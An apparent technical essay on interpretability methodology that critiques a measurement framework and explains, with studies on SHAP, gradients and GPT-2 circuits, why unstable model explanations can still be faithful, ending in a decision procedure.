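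Anyone who uses the framework should check its numbers and citations against the original sources, because many of its worked figures are hypothetical and it contains errors. One example compares a score of 0.48 with made-up baselines of 0.38 and 0.33. In another, a model scores 0.78 against a baseline of 0.44, but the framework gives the gap as 0.04 instead of 0.34. The framework also attributes control tasks to a paper on structural probes, but they come from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. The closest figures in that paper to the framework's accuracies of 90% and 85% are 97.3% and 92.8%.

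Its warning about rare components is also exaggerated. It suggests that if 12 of 144 heads belong to a circuit, more than nine in ten of the heads selected by a method with an AUROC of 0.9 could be false positives. But if scores for heads inside and outside the circuit are normally distributed with equal spread, a cutoff that finds 80% of the circuit's heads would have a precision of about 30%. That is still poor, so the advice to report precision is sound.

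The framework treats a reliability of 0.7 as acceptable, citing Nunnally's 1978 textbook. Li and colleagues took their minimum of 0.9 from the 1994 edition. The appropriate minimum depends on what the scores are for.

*Case Study*, part of the same website, applies the framework to SAE features and rates the evidence for them as weak. It argues that a result can't be valid if a second training run doesn't reproduce it, which is stricter than the attenuation formula justifies. Its account of the evidence is also partly out of date, because it says that stability across seeds has not been systematically measured, and Gerasimov and colleagues have since compared 96 dictionaries.

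Its multitrait-multimethod matrix is more useful, mainly because it shows how few comparisons have been made. The matrix has four rows, for two SAE seeds, a probe and an analysis of the model's weights. Only one of the six possible comparisons has a result, the one between the two seeds, and it is closer to a test of reliability than of validity. The matrix also covers only one concept at a time, so even a complete matrix could not show whether the methods tell concepts apart.

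A researcher could fill in a better matrix with a manageable experiment. They could choose ten concepts, such as French text or legal citations, then train a probe for each concept and find its best-matching feature in each of two SAEs. Running all 30 detectors on the same held-out texts would give the full set of correlations. The probe for French should correlate more strongly with the features for French than with the probe for legal citations.

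## Deciding whether an unstable explanation is faithful

Two runs of the same method can give different explanations of a single prediction. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a loan applicant, Alice, whom a model rejects with high confidence. The paper explains the decision with SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by comparing the application with a sample of other cases. In one run, the three most important factors were the credit amount, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In another run, with the same model and application, they were savings, the checking account and credit history.

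Such complete disagreement was unusual on these data. With this type of model, the factor with the highest average importance ranked first in about 96% of runs, but in only 70% on a larger credit dataset.

Both of Alice's lists may be correct. After choosing among the criteria that Shanklin and colleagues compared, a researcher needs to find out why the explanation changed. A faithful explanation can be unstable for at least five reasons, and each needs its own test.

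### The model changed

When retraining changes how a model works, as it may have done for Swamy's networks, the explanation should change too. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) proved that two classifiers can have very different gradients even if they give every input the same label. For any classifier that sorts inputs into two classes by the sign of a score, and any unrelated function g that is bounded, continuous and piecewise differentiable, there is a second classifier that gives every input the same label as the first. The second classifier's score has the same gradient as g everywhere except in a strip around the decision boundary, and this strip can be arbitrarily thin.

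The proof constructs the second classifier by shifting g up by a constant wherever the first classifier's label is positive and down by a constant wherever it is negative. Adding a constant doesn't change the gradient, and the steep join between the pieces fits inside the strip.

Suppose a bank approves everyone whose income is above zero on a standardised scale, and let g be the sine of the applicant's age. The new score is sin(age) + 2 for incomes above zero and sin(age) − 2 for incomes below. It approves the same people, because a sine always lies between −1 and 1. Away from the boundary, the score's gradient is zero for income and usually nonzero for age. The gradient correctly describes how the score responds to a small change, but it would mislead anyone who took it as the reason for the decision, since age never affects who gets a loan.

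The theorem requires only the labels to match. If two models gave the same scores throughout a region, their gradients there would also be the same.

To see how much gradients differ in practice, Black and colleagues trained hundreds of networks on each of several datasets, varying either the random seed or a single training example. They then compared the five features with the largest gradients. The table shows the average share of those five features that two explanations had in common. The first column of figures is a baseline that compares different inputs to the same model.

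| Dataset | Different inputs, same model | Same input, new seed | Same input, one training example removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk (Germany) | 20% | 27% | 49% |
| Seizures | 14% | 12% | 25% |
| Warfarin dose | 37% | 67% | 92% |
| Income | 46% | 83% | 89% |
| Credit default (Taiwan) | 55% | 76% | 91% |

The German credit data illustrate the theorem poorly, because for 57% of the test cases, at least two of the 24 models compared disagreed about the label with new seeds. The seizure data illustrate it better, because any models disagreed on only 6% of cases, yet explanations from different seeds overlapped no more than explanations of different inputs did.

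A plain gradient involves no sampling, so these differences must come from the models. Bensmail (2026), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, also separated the effects of the model from those of the explainer. Bensmail fitted 10,000 logistic regressions to distinguish tumours from normal tissue by the activity of 1,000 genes, using 100 strengths of regularisation (a penalty on large coefficients) on each of 100 random splits of the data. Within a split, each strength has exactly one best solution, and SHAP always gives the same explanation for the same logistic regression. Any difference between two SHAP explanations from one split therefore came from the regularisation.

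The strongly and weakly regularised models differed in accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points, but they ranked different genes highest. LIME, the study's other explainer, ranked the gene HMGCS2 among the top 50 in 73 of the 100 splits for strongly regularised models and in none for weakly regularised models.

Researchers in this field often average such explanations over a range of settings and publish the top genes. Bensmail simulated 50 researchers who did this. For 43 of them, the published list combined the genes of strongly and weakly regularised models more fully than any of the 100 models they had averaged did. Such a list can be perfectly repeatable without describing any model whose accuracy anyone has checked. Averaging gradients is more defensible if a team deploys an ensemble that averages its members' scores, because the average gradient is then exactly the ensemble's gradient.

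Bensmail also reconstructed a published study that used 22,835 genes to predict which tumours resist radiation, and refitted its model on 20 resamples of the patients. Two refits shared only about nine of their top 50 genes. Each refit had its own test patients, so the disagreement could have come from explaining predictions for different patients. To check this, Bensmail varied the model and the patients separately, using 40 patients each time.

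| Model | Patients | Average Jaccard index of the top 50 genes |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Different | 0.887 |
| Different | Same | 0.108 |
| Different | Different | 0.099 |

Almost all the disagreement came from the models. The models were not equally good (their AUROCs ranged from 0.745 to 0.883), and Bensmail did not test the genes by intervention. In the tumour study, the models may also have relied on different members of groups of correlated genes. The differences disappeared when Bensmail compressed the genes into principal components, which removes the correlations but discards much of the data.

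To test for this cause, the researcher can freeze the model and repeat the explanation. If the explanation stops changing, the researcher can intervene on each model separately. For example, they can replace a gene's value in both models and check that only the model whose explanation includes the gene responds strongly.

### The model treats similar inputs differently

Suppose a lender's model scores people with incomes below $30,000 by their debts, and everyone else by how long they have held their job. Applicants who earn $29,900 and $30,100 should get different explanations even if they are otherwise identical.

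Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Why do explanations fail?* that a model's behaviour can change abruptly, because the task is complex or the model isn't robust, and that a faithful explanation must then change with it. Two inputs that look alike to a person may also be far apart for the model. They note that researchers often blame the explainer for this kind of instability. Bove and colleagues assume from the start that the explanations are faithful, so their argument shows that an unstable explanation can be faithful, but not how to tell whether a particular one is.

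Some explanations give the smallest change to an input that would alter the prediction. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*, describe how two neighbouring inputs may be close to different parts of the decision boundary, so the smallest change can point in a different direction for each.

A researcher can test whether the model or the explainer caused the change by moving from one input to the other in small steps. At each step, they recompute the explanation and measure how the model responds when they change the debts. If the debts drop out of the explanation at the same step where they stop affecting the score, the explanation changed because the model's behavior did. If the explanation changes while the model's response stays the same, the explainer caused the change. Researchers could run the same test on rephrased prompts that seem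 to use different circuits.

### Several answers are correct

Consider a model that outputs the larger of two numbers, max(x1, x2), where each number is between 0 and 1. If both are 1, then x1 guarantees an output of 1 whatever x2 is, and x2 does the same whatever x1 is. Each is a minimal sufficient explanation, meaning that it determines the output and contains nothing superfluous. The two explanations have no inputs in common, so a method that picked one at random on each run would have an average Jaccard index of 0.5 between runs, even though every explanation it gave would be correct.

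Averaging the two explanations gives each input 0.5, which is also its Shapley value. This is a reasonable way to divide the credit, but 0.5 is not the effect of removing an input. Setting either input alone to zero leaves the output at 1, and setting both to zero lowers it to 0.

*Causes and Explanations in the Structural-Model Approach* (2013) gives a similar example of two arsonists, either of whom could have started a fire alone. Under its formal definition, each arsonist's act explains the fire, but the two acts together do not, because the combination isn't minimal. *Causes and Explanations*, which sets out this theory, also rules out "one or the other" as an explanation, partly because such lists could grow without limit. It recommends adding a variable to the causal model to represent the whole disjunction. For the maximum, that variable would be "at least one input is 1", and an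 explanation using it would be the same in every run.

A single prediction can have an enormous number of correct explanations. Suppose a model outputs 1 if at least 10 of its 20 inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. When all 20 inputs are 1, any ten of them form a minimal sufficient explanation, so there are 184,756 such explanations. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) proves that the number can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) found an image of a handwritten digit with about 482 billion sufficient explanations, some of them very different from each other. It concludes that a single explanation is not informative enough and that researchers should summarise the whole set, for instance by listing the pixels that appear in every explanation.

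Even methods that return several explanations can miss some. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) discusses a review in which either of two word pairs, "tastes" and "good" or "tastes" and "refreshing", is enough for the prediction. A method that looks only for sets with no words in common would find only one of these pairs.

A claim about the whole model, rather than one prediction, may have only one correct version. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* also considers sets of inputs whose values determine the output in every possible case. The inputs shared by any two such sets are also enough to determine the output, so there is a unique smallest set. For the maximum of two inputs, that set contains both. Two methods that disagree about one prediction may therefore still agree about the model as a whole.

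### Two circuits for one task

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for different circuits that could each complete the sentence about Mary and John with every other connection set to zero. They penalised each new search for reusing edges from earlier ones. Two of the circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. These two shared only 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 4.1%, while random circuits of the same sizes would share about 46. The paper reports similar pairs for eight other tasks.

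They conclude that a task has no single privileged mechanism in the model. This is well supported if a mechanism means any circuit that gives the right answers. Some of their other results suggest that the circuits have more in common than the overlap implies:

- When they removed the first circuit's edges from the full model, 93% of the second circuit's edges were still there, but accuracy fell to 46%, about what guessing between two names would give. If the second circuit were a complete alternative route, the model should have coped better.
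- Across 20 circuits, only 11 edges appeared in all of them. These 11 edges alone achieved over 90% accuracy.
- With a different search method, the two least similar circuits had an overlap of 6% when the search rewarded only right answers, and 34% when it rewarded matching the model's full output distribution. A stricter claim left fewer ways to satisfy it.

Chen and colleagues narrowed the shared edges to three that reached 86.7% accuracy by themselves. Removing any one of the three from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two lowered it to about 31%. A researcher who removed one edge at a time would have concluded that none mattered. When the search excluded all three, it found no good circuit for the whole task, but it found one for each of the two sentence templates.

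To establish that several answers are correct, a researcher therefore needs to test each one alone and then remove them, first one at a time and then together. As with the maximum, if there are two correct answers, removing either one should have little effect, while removing both should have a large effect.

### The same content in different coordinates

Two dictionaries can span the same subspace with different features, as with the rotated bases. Classifier outputs are a simpler example. Many networks give each class a score, called a logit, and compute probabilities from only the differences between logits. Suppose one network has logits of 2x and 0 for two classes, and another has −3x and −5x. The difference is 2x in both, so they give the same probabilities for every x. But as x increases, the first class's logit rises in the first network and falls in the second.

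Bensmail may have found a case where explanations differ because the networks do. In the same tumour study, Bensmail trained 100 neural networks with different seeds on each of 100 splits and used SHAP to explain the logit of one class. In 79 splits, a group of about three networks had explanations that pointed roughly the opposite way from the rest. With LIME, which explains the probability instead, the explanations formed a single group in every split. Bensmail notes that a reversed logit explanation doesn't prove that those networks favour the opposite class. Explaining the difference between the logits would show whether the reversal is real.

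The general test is to compare a quantity that does not depend on the coordinates. For logits, this is the difference between them. For two sets of dictionary features, it could be the effect of removing the whole subspace that each set spans. Chen and colleagues argue that a change of coordinates does not explain their results, because the circuits' edges were distributed differently across layers. Renumbering the heads within each layer would not turn one circuit into the other.

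### Noise around the right answer

A method can also give estimates that are individually poor but correct on average. If its error has a constant part, the bias, and a random part with standard deviation SD, then the typical error after averaging k independent runs is:

typical error = √(bias² + SD²/k)

The table compares two invented methods.

| Method | Bias | SD | Typical error, one run | Typical error, average of 16 runs |
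|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Noisy | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

A researcher who chose by repeatability would take the stable method. That is the better choice for a single run, but averaging two runs of the noisy method gives a typical error of 0.14. For the noisy method, only the average should be called faithful.

To calculate what a feature contributes, SHAP replaces the other features with values from a background sample, so the result changes with the sample. Hwang and colleagues compared random samples of 100 cases with a set of 100 cluster centres, which vary much less between runs. On a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, the explanations from cluster centres were far more stable. But their average distance from an explanation that used all the training data was 0.026 to 0.051, compared with 0.006 to 0.010 for random samples. Cluster centres define a slightly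 different comparison, so the extra distance is not purely an error, but it has the same effect as a bias for someone who wants to compare an applicant with the actual population.

An exact calculation on a few cases can reveal a bias. With eight features, for example, there are only 256 combinations to evaluate.

Researchers should average scores before taking absolute values or applying a cutoff, because those steps discard information. If a component has no effect and its score has an SD of 0.20, the average of its absolute scores is about 0.16, while the average of its signed scores approaches zero. This advice applies to repeated estimates of the same quantity. If two models respond to a gene in opposite ways, a signed average hides a real effect in each.

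Rankings can be unstable even when the scores hardly change. For the same borrowers and one type of network, 49% of pairs of runs differed in their top three features by more than the study's threshold, while almost none exceeded the threshold for distance between scores. Features with nearly equal scores easily swap ranks, so reporting them as tied is more accurate than reporting either order.

### The stable explanation that says nothing

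Laugel and colleagues point out that an explainer that gives the same explanation for every input is perfectly stable, however wrong that explanation is. The measure they discuss divides the change in the explanation between two neighbouring inputs by the distance between them and takes the largest value, so a constant explanation scores zero, the best possible result.

Whether a reliability coefficient exposes the problem depends on the objects of measurement. If they are the inputs, the constant explanation produces no variance between them, so the coefficient is undefined. The coefficient is 1 if they are the features, because the explanation ranks them in the same order every time.

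### The case for requiring robustness

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that interpretability must be reproducible if people are to rely on it. They are mainly concerned with models that give plausible answers for bad reasons, because there is then no visible error to check the explanation against. If a method finds a different mechanism in each run, its report of faulty reasoning may be noise. They also argue that explanations that stay the same under perturbation should tend to be faithful.

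Requiring explanations to be reproducible would also have a practical benefit, because it would limit a company's freedom to choose the explanation that suits it. Bove and colleagues cite work showing that companies can do this when several explanations are available.

Lee and colleagues nevertheless call reproducibility "necessary but not sufficient", and their example shows why. Suppose a translation model has learned from data in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that activates before a masculine Spanish article might be responding to men or to doctors, and only the second would suggest bias. Both interpretations would hold every time on data like the training data, but a sentence about a male nurse would distinguish them.

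They also rate probing as reproducible. That is fair when a researcher refits a probe on the same template, but Noël got very different directions for one concept from 36 wordings.

Their requirement is reasonable for the claim but too strict for each explanation. In all five situations above, something repeats: the explanation of one frozen model, the point at which the model's behaviour changes, the set of sufficient inputs, the shared subspace, or the average. If nothing repeats at any level, there is no good reason to believe the explanation. But whether two runs match doesn't prove either of them right or wrong, and the attenuation bound can't establish whether a single explanation is faithful.

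### A decision procedure

1. Write down the claim, including the model, the inputs and what would count as evidence against it.
2. Freeze the model and the input, then repeat the explanation about ten times. Change the method's seed or, if the method is deterministic, the background cases or prompts it uses.
3. Find the source of the variation by changing the model, the inputs and the explainer's settings separately. Hwang and colleagues generally found more variation from retraining on small datasets and more from the explainer on large ones, so neither can be assumed to dominate.
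4. Test each version by intervening on inputs that played no part in producing it. Remove the components of each version separately and then together, and compare the effects with those of a random choice of the same size.
5. Use the results to decide what to report.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The explanation is steady for each frozen model and passes the test on that model | Narrow the claim to the model studied |
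| The explanation and the model's response change at the same inputs | Narrow the claim to each range of inputs |
| Each version passes alone, and only removing them together does much harm | Report the set of answers, or what they have in common |
| The versions differ, but a comparison that ignores coordinates agrees | Report the shared subspace or difference |
| Single runs are erratic, but their average passes and matches exact calculations | Report the average with its standard error |
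| Neither the versions nor their average does better than a random choice | Reject the explanation |

In Alice's case, the model and the application were the same in both runs, so retraining and differences between inputs can't explain the disagreement. The most likely cause is the sampling inside SHAP. On the larger credit dataset, one explanation took about ten seconds on a single GPU, so generating sixteen to average would take less than three minutes. If credit history and savings were still nearly tied after averaging, the lender should report them as tied.
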